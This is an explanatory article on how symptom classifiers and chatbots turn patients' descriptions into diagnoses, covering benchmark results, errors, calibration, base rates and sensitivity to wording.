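# Automated diagnosis from patients' symptom descriptions: misclassification, manipulation and the role of explanations

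## How software turns a symptom description into a diagnosis

Automated diagnosis from symptom descriptions uses software to work out, from a patient's own words, which illness the patient probably has or how soon they need care. A *symptom classifier* assigns a free-text description to one of a list of diagnoses. A *symptom checker* is a product for the public, usually an app or a web page, that takes symptoms and returns possible causes, advice on urgency, or both. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, many people have also asked a *large language model* (LLM) about their symptoms. An LLM is trained on very large amounts of text and answers in free text.

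Doctors also get much of their information from what patients tell them. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study of diagnosis by chatbot, cites estimates that 75–80% of diagnoses are based on the patient's history alone. But a doctor taking a history can ask about things the patient would not have thought to mention in a typed message.

If a patient types "Dry silvery scales keep peeling off my elbows, and they itch," a doctor would probably think of psoriasis, a chronic skin disease. Software can reach the same diagnosis by counting terms in the message, using a language model trained further for this task, or asking an LLM.

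### Counting words

The method that needs the least computing power ignores grammar almost entirely. A developer takes several hundred descriptions already labelled with the correct diagnosis and lists every word in them, usually along with every pair of neighbouring words (such as "silvery scales"). The software then converts each new message into a row of numbers, one for each entry on the list, nearly all of them zero.

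The numbers are weighted counts. The standard weighting is TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. It gives a term more weight the more often it occurs in the message, and less weight the more training texts contain it:

$$\text{tfidf}(t,d) = \text{tf}(t,d) \times \ln\frac{N}{\text{df}(t)}$$

Here tf(t,d) is the number of times term t occurs in message d, N is the number of training texts, and df(t) is the number of those texts that contain t. Suppose that 800 of 960 training texts contain "my" and only 16 contain "silvery". Then "my" gets a weight of ln(960/800) = 0.18 and "silvery" gets ln(960/16) = 4.09, more than twenty times as much. Ahmed (2026), in *Is a 9B Decision Foundation Model Needed for Symptom-to-Disease Classification?*, used a common variant in which a word typed three times counts about twice as much as a word typed once.

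A linear classifier turns this row of numbers into one score per disease. For each disease k it stores a weight for every term, multiplies that weight by the term's TF-IDF value x, and adds up the results along with a constant:

$$z_k = b_k + \sum_t w_{k,t}\,x_t$$

Training sets the weights. If "silvery" appears mostly in psoriasis texts, it gets a high weight for psoriasis and a low or negative weight for migraine. The program contains no medical information other than these weights. A word that never occurred in the training texts has no place in the row and adds nothing to any score.

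### From scores to one label

Scores can be any size, positive or negative. A formula called softmax converts them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total over all K diseases:

$$P(c_k \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the list has only three diseases on it, and the message about the elbows gets these (again invented) scores:

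| Disease | Score z | e^z | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psoriasis | 4.0 | 54.60 | 84.4% |
| Impetigo (a bacterial skin infection) | 2.0 | 7.39 | 11.4% |
| Fungal infection | 1.0 | 2.72 | 4.2% |

The program returns the disease with the highest probability, psoriasis. Some programs show the percentage next to it, and some show the runners-up.

Softmax uses only the differences between scores. Scores of −6, −8 and −9 would produce the same percentages as 4, 2 and 1, so a high percentage means that one disease fits better than the others on the list, but not necessarily that it fits well. Because the percentages must also add up to 100, the software still assigns a listed illness to a patient whose actual illness is missing from the list. Researchers call such a list a *closed label set*.

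Training also uses softmax. For each training text, the software computes the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct disease. This penalty is called cross-entropy, and the software adjusts the weights to reduce it. For the patient with the itchy elbows, the penalty is 0.17 if the correct disease is psoriasis and 2.17 if it is impetigo. A linear classifier trained this way is called a logistic regression. The other common choice, the linear support vector machine, sets its weights to leave as wide a gap as possible between diseases and simply picks the disease with the highest score. Ahmed timed both on a laptop processor, and each took less than a thousandth of a second per message.

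### Fine-tuning a language model

A word counter treats "flaky" and "scaly" as unrelated. A pretrained language model already encodes some of the relationship between them, because its developers trained it on a large body of text, for instance by having it fill in missing words. The model splits a message into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers. Many layers then adjust each token's numbers according to the tokens around it, so "cold" gets different numbers in "common cold" and "cold hands". To turn the model into a classifier, a developer adds a final layer that produces one score per disease and continues the training on labelled descriptions, which is called *fine-tuning*. The scores go through softmax as before.

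*CLIN-LLM* (2025) describes a diagnostic system built on BioBERT, a model pretrained on biomedical papers. BioBERT predicts the disease, a second component retrieves related medical evidence, and a third generates a treatment recommendation. *An Advanced NLP Framework for Automated Medical Diagnosis with DeBERTa* (2025) describes a classifier built on DeBERTa, a general-purpose language model.

Ahmed worked with something much larger: Clef-Flash, a model from the internet company Cloudflare with 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It takes in the description, a question and the names of all the candidate diseases together, and scores every name in a single pass without generating any text. Retraining all 9 billion parameters would take far more hardware than one person usually has, so Ahmed froze most of them and trained small add-ons, a technique called low-rank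 adaptation. In place of changing a large weight matrix W₀, it learns two thin matrices A and B and adds their scaled product:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here r is the width of the thin matrices and α is a fixed scaling number. With r = 16, adapting a square matrix of 4,096 rows means learning about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The whole run took 34.6 minutes on one graphics card. When Ahmed gave the tuned model a message much like the one about the elbows, it put the probability of psoriasis above 99.99%. (Over a full test set it was right 95% of the time, against nearly 99% for the word counters.)

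### Asking a large language model

An LLM needs no labelled descriptions. The patient types a message, and the model generates a reply one token at a time. At each step it uses softmax to assign probabilities to every token in its vocabulary, whereas a classifier uses softmax to assign probabilities to diseases. So if the reply includes the words "I'm 80% sure this is psoriasis", the 80% is generated text like the rest of the sentence and isn't taken from a table of disease scores.

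A developer who wants a single label can list the permitted answers in the instructions. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) does this with 22 diagnoses, which makes the LLM close to a symptom classifier. But Ahmed points out that generative models often add conversational preamble or break the requested format, so other software has to extract the diagnosis.

Without that restriction, an LLM can also ask the patient for more information. To test how much this helps, Breda and colleagues offered SymptomAI, a set of chatbots built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, to Fitbit app users between June 2025 and April 2026, and randomly assigned 13,917 participants to one of five versions. In one version, the user steered the conversation. The other four interviewed the user first, either with the standard questions that medical students learn (when the symptom started, where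 it is, how bad it is) or with questions the model generated during the conversation. Each conversation led to a ranked list of possible diagnoses, which counted as correct if the top five included the diagnosis the participant had received from a healthcare provider.

The interviewing versions were on average about 28% more accurate than the one that let the user direct the conversation. Whether the questions came from a textbook or from the model made no significant difference. Clinicians who wrote their own lists from the same transcripts did worse than SymptomAI, though they could not ask their own questions. So the useful reply to the elbow patient may well be a question, such as whether anything similar has appeared on the scalp or knees.

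### The usual test bed

Researchers often test symptom classifiers on Symptom2Disease, a public dataset that Niyar Barman posted on the data-sharing site Kaggle in 2023. It contains 1,200 symptom descriptions, each labelled with one of 24 diseases, with 50 descriptions per disease. All are written in the first person and in everyday language. They run from 12 to 55 words and average about 31.

Ahmed groups six of the 24 diseases as infections with fever or similar general symptoms (dengue, malaria, typhoid, chicken pox, pneumonia and the common cold), five as skin conditions, and four as conditions of the digestive system or liver. The other nine include migraine and varicose veins. Heart attack, stroke and cancer are not in the dataset. One label, "Dimorphic Hemorrhoids", is not a standard medical term. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* uses a version from the site Hugging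 Face that has 22 diseases and leaves out acne and hemorrhoids.

Ahmed found no detailed account of where the texts came from and did not assume that real patients had written them. That is a serious gap in a dataset meant to represent patients, and it casts doubt on every result obtained from the data.

Researchers usually train on 80% of the texts and test on the rest, which gives 960 training texts and 240 test texts (ten per disease).

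### Grading the answer

The simplest measure of a classifier is *accuracy*, the share of all test texts it labels correctly. Accuracy doesn't show how well the classifier does on any one disease, so researchers also report *recall*, the share of true cases of a disease that the classifier finds, and *precision*, the share of its predictions of that disease that are right.

The results for dengue, a mosquito-borne infection, show the difference between recall and precision. Ahmed's test set held ten dengue texts, and the tuned Clef-Flash model labelled eight of them correctly, a recall of 80%. It labelled twelve texts as dengue in all, but four of them described something else, so its precision was 8 out of 12, or 67%. Either number is easy to inflate if the other is allowed to fall. A program that answered "dengue" to all 240 texts would have perfect recall but a precision of only 4%.

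Doctors usually start with a *differential diagnosis*, a ranked list of the conditions that could explain the symptoms, and shorten it as they learn more. The softmax table above is a crude differential diagnosis, with psoriasis first, impetigo second and fungal infection third. A program is more likely to be marked correct if the right condition can appear anywhere on the list than if it must come first, so an accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows how many guesses were allowed.

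*Triage* is the separate task of deciding how urgently a patient needs care and where. The symptom checker company Infermedica uses five levels: self-care, a consultation, a consultation within 24 hours, the emergency department, and an ambulance. Sending the patient with itchy elbows to the emergency department would be *over-triage*. Telling someone with crushing chest pain to rest at home would be *under-triage*, which is the more dangerous mistake. A program that confuses impetigo with psoriasis gets the diagnosis wrong but can still get the triage right, because both call for an ordinary appointment.

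Triage is also harder to evaluate. In *Contrasting rule and machine learning based digital self triage systems*, Naved and Luo (2024) point out that it has no gold standard, because clinicians disagree about where to send the same patient and because a medical record shows where a patient went but not whether that was the right place.

### Who uses the output

Patients at home are the largest group of users. A symptom checker typically gives them a list of conditions ranked by likelihood and advice to seek urgent care, contact their doctor or look after themselves. *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools* (Wallace, Chan and colleagues, 2022) found that the triage advice was right in 49% to 90% of cases, depending on the study. Many symptom checkers use none of the methods described so far. Some follow rules that doctors wrote by hand. The app Ada starts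 from how common each disease is, recalculates the probabilities after every answer and uses them to choose the next question.

Many people now use general-purpose chatbots to interpret their symptoms. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, a quarter said they use chatbots to figure out what is causing their symptoms, and 15% said they use them to help decide whether to go to a doctor (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week ask health-related questions, but that count includes questions about lab results and exercise routines. In Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a study of a year of ChatGPT conversations from a US panel, about a quarter of the health conversations were classic questions about a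 symptom or condition.

Intake and triage staff use the software's output to decide which patients to see first and where to send each one. On US nurse call lines, a nurse typically works through the Schmitt–Thompson protocols, a set of triage rules that Naved and Luo say 95% of these call centres use. Some health systems' websites now offer software based on rules by Schmitt and Thompson, so patients can answer the questions without a nurse. This is quicker, but nobody is there to notice if a patient misunderstands a question.

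Clinicians have the most evidence to check the output against. A doctor who can look at the patient's elbows can treat "psoriasis, 84%" as a suggestion and test it by examining the skin. The lower entries on the list are also worth reading, in case they include a condition the doctor had not considered. A patient reading the same result at home has only the symptoms already described in the message.

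## Why a classifier with a high test score still misdiagnoses

A symptom classifier can label nearly every text in its test set correctly and still misdiagnose many of the people who use it. The results Ahmed published in October 2026 help explain why, because the scores are very high and Ahmed listed every mistake the fine-tuned model made.

After fine-tuning, the 9-billion-parameter Clef-Flash labelled 229 of the 240 Symptom2Disease test texts correctly (95.42%), compared with 65% without fine-tuning. Ahmed's two word-counting classifiers, a logistic regression and a support vector machine trained on the same 960 texts, each labelled 237 correctly (98.75%).

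If anything, the comparison favoured the larger model. Ahmed ran Clef-Flash on the test texts after each of five rounds of training and kept the version that did best on them, so its score is probably slightly too high. The linear classifiers were run on the test texts only once, at the end. Still, the gap is only 11 errors for Clef-Flash against 3, Clef-Flash was trained only once, and the 95% confidence intervals (92.0–97.4% and 96.4–99.6%) overlap slightly. Ahmed hadn't saved Clef-Flash's answers to individual texts, so the models couldn't be compared text by text. It is safe to conclude only that nine billion parameters brought no advantage on this dataset.

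### Telltale words

A program that ignores grammar can score this well on Symptom2Disease only if the words alone are enough to identify the illness. The texts are short, each describes one illness, and many of the illnesses have their own vocabulary, such as "silvery scales" for psoriasis. So the benchmark barely tests whether a model understands what a patient means.

The scores for single diseases also support this. Clef-Flash correctly identified none of the ten asthma texts before it was fine-tuned on 960 examples from the dataset, and all ten afterwards. A language model of that size very probably had some information about asthma already, so fine-tuning more likely taught it which phrases in this dataset go with which label. Ahmed also tried giving the untuned model a short description of each disease, adapted from the US government's MedlinePlus reference. This did not improve accuracy,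 which went from 62.9% to 61.7%.

The test score may also be inflated because the test set contains near-copies of training texts. The origin of the texts is unknown, so some may be close paraphrases of others, and a random split would then put near-copies in both sets.

### The eleven errors

These are all of the fine-tuned model's mistakes, with the overlaps in symptoms that Ahmed suggested as explanations:

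| Correct label | Model's answer | Possible overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Dengue | Chicken pox | Rash with fever |
| Dengue | Typhoid | Fever, abdominal symptoms |
| Typhoid | Dengue | Fever, headache, body aches |
| Cervical spondylosis (wear in the neck) | Dengue | Neck and body aches |
| Fungal infection | Dengue | Rash, otherwise unclear |
| Allergy | Dengue | None clear |
| Psoriasis | Chicken pox | Itchy rash |
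| Peptic ulcer disease | Gastroesophageal reflux disease | Burning in the upper abdomen |
| Urinary tract infection | Diabetes | Frequent urination |
| Hypertension | Diabetes | Fatigue, dizziness, blurred vision |
| Hypertension | Drug reaction | None clear |

Six of the eleven errors involve dengue. In one, the model classified an allergy as dengue, a mistake a doctor would be unlikely to make. Ahmed thinks the model gives too much weight to fever, rash and aches as signs of dengue. This explanation fits some of the errors, but no clinician reviewed them, and Ahmed drafted the notes on overlapping symptoms with the help of an AI system and without the symptom descriptions themselves.

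In nine of the eleven cases, the correct disease was among the model's top three. The list is therefore somewhat useful to a clinician who reads all of it, but of little use to a patient who reads only the first line.

### Illnesses missing from the list

All 240 test texts described a disease on the classifier's list, but a patient may have a disease that isn't on it. Someone having a heart attack, for example, may type that their chest is burning and they feel sick. Heart attack isn't one of the 24 labels, so the classifier would give a different diagnosis, quite possibly gastroesophageal reflux disease (chronic heartburn). Nothing in the output would show that the correct diagnosis wasn't among the labels.

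A closed label set also limits accuracy in a way that the test score doesn't measure. If a fifth of the people using the classifier have an illness that isn't listed, a classifier that correctly diagnoses 98.75% of the others is right for 79% of all users. Adding a "none of these" label helps only if the developer can find training texts that represent every illness left out.

An LLM answering freely can name any disease, but if a developer gives it a list of permitted answers, the right one may again be missing. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this situation in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of medical licensing exams, they replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. All six LLMs did worse than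 on the original questions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84%, and Llama-3.3-70B from 81% to 43%. A model that had worked out the original answer should have chosen the new option when that answer was missing, so Bedi and colleagues suspect that the models were partly matching familiar patterns.

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* describes a more direct test of that suspicion, using problems on which familiar patterns lead to the wrong answer. The four best models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1, scored 48–52%, while five physicians averaged 66%. All these models are now old. In the experiment by Bedi and colleagues, the two models that reason at length before answering lost the least accuracy, so newer models may well lose less.

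In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams, but used a different replacement for the correct answer, "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose it 19% of the time and GPT-4o 38%. The rest of the time they picked an answer that was certainly wrong. These figures probably overstate the problem, because the questions still contained all their original information, which gave a model some reason to reject "insufficient information" as false. "None of the other answers" is a fairer test, and the models often failed that too.

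### Two illnesses, or two that look alike

A patient can have psoriasis and diabetes at once. Softmax can't express that, because the diseases compete for the same 100%. Suppose a message gives strong evidence for both, so that each gets a score of 4 while the other 22 diseases get 0. Each of the two then comes out at

$$\frac{e^{4}}{2e^{4} + 22} = \frac{54.6}{131.2} \approx 42\%$$

If a patient has only one of two diseases but describes symptoms that fit both equally well, the classifier could give the same probabilities as for a patient who has both. It then prints one label in either case. A developer can avoid this by giving each disease its own yes-or-no probability, so that the probabilities no longer have to add up to 100%. But this requires training texts with more than one label, and every text in Symptom2Disease has exactly one.

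Giving each case a single label is also unrealistic. Fraser, Crossland and colleagues (2023) used data from real emergency patients in *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy*. They noted that most written test cases point to one diagnosis, which makes accuracy easy to calculate but doesn't reflect most of the real assessments in their study. They counted a program as correct if it matched at least one of the patient's diagnoses, even if it missed another.

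Different illnesses can also produce the same message. "Fever, headache and aching all over since yesterday" could be influenza, dengue, typhoid or malaria. If 70% of the people who send exactly those words have influenza, no program can do better than answering "influenza" every time and being wrong about the other 30%. Adding parameters won't help, because the missing information isn't in the text. Getting it requires asking the patient or doing a blood test.

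*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan et al., 2026) gives an example in which a patient reports stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, which fit appendicitis. The patient then mentions watery diarrhoea, and that relatives who ate the same lunch are also ill, which makes gastroenteritis far more likely. The first diagnosis was premature, even though it agreed with everything the patient had said up to that point.

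### Test texts and real messages

Patients often digress when they describe their symptoms. *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025) presents a benchmark of 3,600 cases in which an LLM wrote up the same symptoms plainly, with some digression, and with a lot of digression. In the middle version of a psoriasis case, the patient complains of red, tender skin, then recalls a childhood sunburn at the beach before mentioning the dents in their nails. The patient never mentions silvery scales, a typical sign of psoriasis. A classifier that counts words would add up any weights it had learned for "sunburned" and "face" along with those for every other word.

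Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data*, measured how much this sort of thing costs. They had Llama-3.1-8B rewrite 1,200 clean descriptions of 24 diseases (the same size and number of diseases as Symptom2Disease) with repetition, asides and personal stories, keeping the original labels. Then they compared four classifiers. One was naive Bayes, a simple method that works from word counts, and the other three were fine-tuned language models:

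| Classifier | Accuracy on clean text | Accuracy under heavy noise | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 | 97.1% | 87.1% | 10.0 |
| ClinicalBERT | 97.9% | 86.2% | 11.7 |
| Naive Bayes on TF-IDF | 93.8% | 77.5% | 16.3 |
| BERT | 98.3% | 79.2% | 19.1 |

On clean text the three language models score within about a point of each other, with BERT first. Under heavy noise they are eight points apart and BERT is last of the three, so a ranking on clean text is a poor guide to which classifier to use on messy text. Differences of two or three points here may be chance, since ClinicalBERT scored lower with medium noise (83.8%) than with heavy noise. Pretraining can bring an advantage that Ahmed's test couldn't reveal, since FLAN-T5 and ClinicalBERT lost fewer points under noise than naive Bayes did, but BERT lost more.

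Exam questions show a similar drop. Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, took 1,000 MedQA cases and had an LLM retell each one as a clinician, as a patient under financial strain, and as a patient who talks in terms of family and tradition. A separate automated check confirmed that the retellings kept every original fact. Twelve open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters averaged 63.5% on the clinical version and 54.6% and 53.1% on the two patient versions. In one case, a patient with frontotemporal dementia says "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", which means the patient has no hallucinations. Given that version, eight of eleven models chose Lewy body dementia, a disease in which hallucinations are typical. The patient versions were more than twice as long as the clinical ones and often contained extra details, so Singh and colleagues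 don't attribute the drop to voice alone.

In all of these experiments an LLM played the patient, which is the main weakness of the recent evidence. Apartsin and Aperstein acknowledge this openly. Only one of their thirteen case studies tested its classifiers on text written by real patients. *MIMIC-SR-ICD11* (2025) is meant to be more realistic, but it turns hospital discharge notes into first-person reports, so what the patient first typed or said has already passed through a clinician.

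Results from real patients are fewer and more mixed. SymptomAI's list of five diagnoses included the right one for roughly 73–78% of the lay people in the two groups that Breda and colleagues studied. Fraser and colleagues gave several programs the symptoms that 30 patients had entered while waiting in a Rhode Island emergency department. The first diagnosis matched one of the hospital's diagnoses in 30% of cases for Ada, 33% for ChatGPT 4.0, and 40% for both ChatGPT 3.5 and the WebMD symptom checker.

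Those numbers are far below 98.75%, but three emergency physicians who had only the same symptom data averaged 47%, so the shortfall comes largely from how little a list of symptoms reveals. Recent models can do very well on real hospital cases. *Performance evaluation of large language models* reports that on retrospective cases of 154 emergency patients at a hospital in Zhejiang, China, DeepSeek-V3 got the main diagnosis right 90% of the time and ChatGPT-4o 86%, against 77.5% for junior physicians. However, a patient using a phone at home doesn't have a hospital case file to give the model.

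### Labels that may be wrong

A test score also measures accuracy correctly only if the labels are right. Three wrong labels among the 240 test texts could account for every error the linear classifiers made, and nobody has checked the labels. The text labelled allergy that the model classified as dengue could be a serious error by the model, or the label could be wrong.

Some of the labels can't be inferred from a description, even in principle. Hypertension often causes no symptoms, according to Ahmed's own summary of it, and doctors diagnose it by measuring blood pressure. A text labelled "hypertension" that mentions headaches and dizziness could describe many other conditions. A classifier that labels it correctly has probably learned how this dataset describes hypertension, which is of little use to a patient.

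Real diagnoses also make ambiguous labels. In just under a quarter of cases, Fraser and colleagues had to discuss whether a program's answer matched the diagnosis. For a patient whom the hospital had diagnosed with "acute bilateral back pain", they accepted "lumbar strain" and rejected a herniated disc. Another pair of doctors might have decided differently, and with 30 cases each decision changes the score by more than three percentage points.

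Emergency physicians can disagree about how soon a patient needs care. In *AcuityBench*, Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026) had five of them judge cases independently, and the physicians were too divided to settle on an answer in 217 of the 667 cases judged this way. The share was higher for messages that patients had posted on Reddit (133 of 362). Diagnosis is a different task from triage, but a dataset that gives every text a single label from an unknown source cannot record this kind of doubt.

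### When 99% doesn't mean 99%

A classifier's mistakes are easier to tolerate if its percentages are *calibrated*, meaning that about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% are right. Ahmed did not test whether Clef-Flash is calibrated, and there are reasons to doubt that it is. For example, when Ahmed removed the clause about silvery scales from a psoriasis text, the model gave impetigo 99.59% based on an itchy, cracked, bleeding rash.

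Training encourages this overconfidence. In the earlier example, psoriasis, impetigo and fungal infection had scores of 4, 2 and 1, which gave psoriasis 84.4% and a cross-entropy penalty of 0.17. If training doubles the scores to 8, 4 and 2, psoriasis rises to 98.0% and the penalty falls to 0.02, although the order of the diseases is the same and the program has no new information about skin. As long as the program classifies the training texts correctly, larger scores keep reducing the penalty, so the percentages drift towards 100. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides all the scores by one number chosen using separate texts. This brings the percentages closer, on average, to how often the diagnoses are correct, but it doesn't change any diagnosis.

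To measure calibration, researchers usually sort the answers into groups by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here B_m is one of M groups and n is the total number of answers. Tahermazandarani and colleagues used ten groups, and asked five LLMs to state a confidence with each exam answer. These are the results on the unaltered questions:

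| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 0.19 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.0% | 90.8% | 0.17 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 0.49 |

Mistral-7B was wrong half the time but almost always answered with full confidence. GPT-5's confidence was close to calibrated, which is progress, but its average fell only to 69% when the right option was missing. Warning the models that the clinical details might be incomplete made little difference for any of them.

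Good calibration on average can also hide bad calibration where it matters. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026), a preregistered study of general tasks, found that models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports a medical example. In most conditions the model was right every time but stated a confidence of about 75–85%, so overall it looked underconfident. When signs of Alzheimer's disease competed with signs of depression, it was right in four of nine answers (44%) but still 73% confident. Nine answers are too few for the exact figure to mean much, but look-alike diseases are where one would expect overconfidence.

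Besides asking an LLM how confident it is, one can, for example, use the probabilities of the tokens it generates, or ask the same question repeatedly and count how often the answers agree. Ren and colleagues compared 27 methods of estimating confidence while revealing each patient's information bit by bit, from a single sentence to the full case. No type of method was reliable throughout, and some that did well on two datasets did badly on the third. Their own method looks up the typical symptoms of the proposed disease and checks which ones the patient has reported, which are missing and which contradict it. It did better than the other 27 on all three datasets, perhaps because it takes account of how much is still unknown.

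### Rare diseases and false alarms

Even a perfectly calibrated classifier becomes miscalibrated when the mix of patients changes. Symptom2Disease has 50 texts for each disease, so a program trained on it treats typhoid as equally common as a cold. In most places typhoid is much rarer, so the program greatly overestimates the probability of typhoid and other rare diseases.

Dengue shows how large. The fine-tuned model's recall of 80% came from 8 of 10 dengue texts, and its four false alarms came from the other 230 texts, a rate of 1.74%. If p is the share of patients who have dengue, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then

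$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

The table applies these rates to 100,000 messages:

| Patients with dengue | Dengue cases found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 24 (as in the test) | 3,333 | 1,667 | 67% |
| 1 in 100 | 800 | 1,722 | 32% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 80 | 1,737 | 4% |

The classifier is the same in every row. The number of false alarms hardly changes, because nearly everyone in all three groups is free of dengue, while the number of true cases falls from thousands to 80. At 1 in 1,000, about 22 of every 23 people the classifier labels as having dengue don't have it.

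Both rates come from small samples. With 8 successes out of 10, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94%, and with 4 false alarms out of 230, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 0.7% to 4.4%. (These are 95% intervals, calculated with the Wilson method that Ahmed used for overall accuracy.) At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, precision would be about 12% if both rates were at the best end of their intervals and about 1% if both were at the worst. The 4% estimate is therefore very rough, but most alarms would be false anywhere in that range.

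The false-alarm rate would also vary in practice with the mix of patients. Ahmed's four false alarms came from texts about a neck condition, a fungal infection, typhoid and an allergy, and none of the ten texts about colds caused one. A clinic that mostly sees colds might get fewer false alarms than the table suggests, and one that sees a lot of typhoid might get more.

A developer who knows how common a disease is among the users can correct for it. The method is to convert the program's probability to odds and multiply by the ratio of the real odds of the disease to its odds in the training set. Suppose the classifier gives dengue 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. In the training set the odds of dengue were 1 to 23, and among patients they are 1 to 999. So the corrected odds are

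$$9 \times \frac{1/999}{1/23} \approx 0.21$$

which is a probability of about 17%. This works only if the 90% was calibrated to begin with. It also needs a figure for how common dengue is among the people typing, and that depends on the season, where they live and where they have just been on holiday.

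## How the patient's wording changes the answer

Patients with the same illness describe it differently. One writes "flaky" where another writes "scaly", one misspells words, and one leaves out a detail that a doctor would have asked about. These differences can change the diagnosis or advice a program gives, but how they do so depends on whether the program counts words or uses a language model.

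### Synonyms, misspellings, negations and omissions

Take the message about dry, silvery scales on the elbows, with its invented scores of 4 for psoriasis, 2 for impetigo and 1 for a fungal infection. Suppose that "silvery", together with the word pairs it belongs to, added 2.5 points to the psoriasis score and took half a point off the impetigo score. If the patient types "silverry" instead, a word counter has no entry for the word, and both contributions disappear. The scores become 1.5, 2.5 and 1, and the top diagnosis is now impetigo:

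$$P(\text{impetigo}) = \frac{e^{2.5}}{e^{1.5}+e^{2.5}+e^{1}} = \frac{12.18}{19.38} \approx 63\%$$

The result would be the same if the patient had left the word out, or had used a synonym that appears nowhere in the training texts. A synonym that does appear there has its own weights, which may favour a different disease. (Anyone who wanted to mislead the classifier could pick such a word on purpose.)

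Denying a symptom can do more harm than leaving it out. A patient who writes "no chest pain" gives the classifier the words "chest" and "pain" and the pair "chest pain". If these count towards pneumonia, they count just as much as they would for a patient who does have chest pain. The pair "no chest" can cancel them out only if it was common enough in the training texts to get a strong negative weight. In "I don't have any pain in my chest", "don't" and "pain" aren't next to each other, so no pair links them. A patient who lists the symptoms they don't have may therefore push the classifier towards the diseases they are trying to rule out.

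A language model usually handles misspellings better. It splits an unfamiliar word into smaller pieces ("silver" and "ry", for example) and can use the surrounding words to interpret them. *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* cites an experiment in which PhenoBCBERT, a model that finds medical terms in text, still recognised the terms after researchers replaced random letters in them. Synonyms also cause less trouble, because pretraining has already linked many of them.

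Context also allows a language model to represent negation, since the numbers for "pain" change when "no" comes before it. But this isn't reliable, as Singh and colleagues found with the dementia patient who did not see phantoms or spirits. A model also can't detect a symptom the patient leaves out, though a chatbot, unlike a classifier, can ask about it.

Using context also has a drawback. In a word counter, "really" adds the same small amount to each score wherever it appears. In a language model, it also changes the numbers for the words around it, including the symptoms, so the medical facts aren't kept separate from the message's tone or what it reveals about the writer. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) demonstrates this for gender in three open-weight LLMs. Information about a patient's gender was concentrated in particular layers, and altering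 it there while the model was running changed predictions such as the patient's risk of depression. Using gender can be appropriate, since depression is more common in women, but it is a mistake when gender has no bearing on the question.

### Typos, tone and gender

In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues at MIT measured how much such details matter. They took 61 questions from fictional cancer patients and 147 posts from a Reddit forum where doctors answer the public, and changed each in nine ways. Five changes were mechanical, such as adding typos or extra spaces, or putting the whole text in capitals. For the other four, a small LLM swapped or removed the patient's gender, or made the language more uncertain or more "colourful" (dramatic and informal).

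Four LLMs, including GPT-4 and the medical model Palmyra-Med, then answered three yes-or-no questions about each version: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether they should come in for a visit, and whether they needed a test, a referral or some other resource.

Colourful language changed the advice about managing at home in 12.9% of cases, uncertain language in 9.8%, typos in 7.0% and extra spaces in 6.4%. These rates count changes in both directions, although MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* (2025) described the overall result as a 7 to 9 percent increase in advice to self-manage. Colourful language produced a net shift of 6.5 percentage points towards staying at home. For typos the net shift was only about 1 point, which may be chance, so they mostly made the advice less consistent.

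More worryingly, colourful language made the models wrongly tell patients to manage at home 5.9 percentage points more often. When the text contained extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones.

Only LLMs read the altered messages in that experiment, so it couldn't show whether people would have reacted the same way. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) therefore added human readers in *The MedPerturb Dataset*. They asked 36 medical students and four LLMs the same three questions about 800 texts, and collected three student readings of each text. The students recommended managing at home far more often than the models, which hardly ever did.

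The students' advice also seemed steadier when the patient's gender or tone changed. The measure was mutual information, which expresses how much a reader's answer to the original text reveals about the same reader group's answer to the altered one:

$$\text{MI} = \sum_{a,b \in \{0,1\}} P(a,b)\,\ln\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Here a and b are the answers to the original and the altered text (1 for yes, 0 for no), and P(a,b) is how often they occur together. A higher value is meant to indicate more stable advice.

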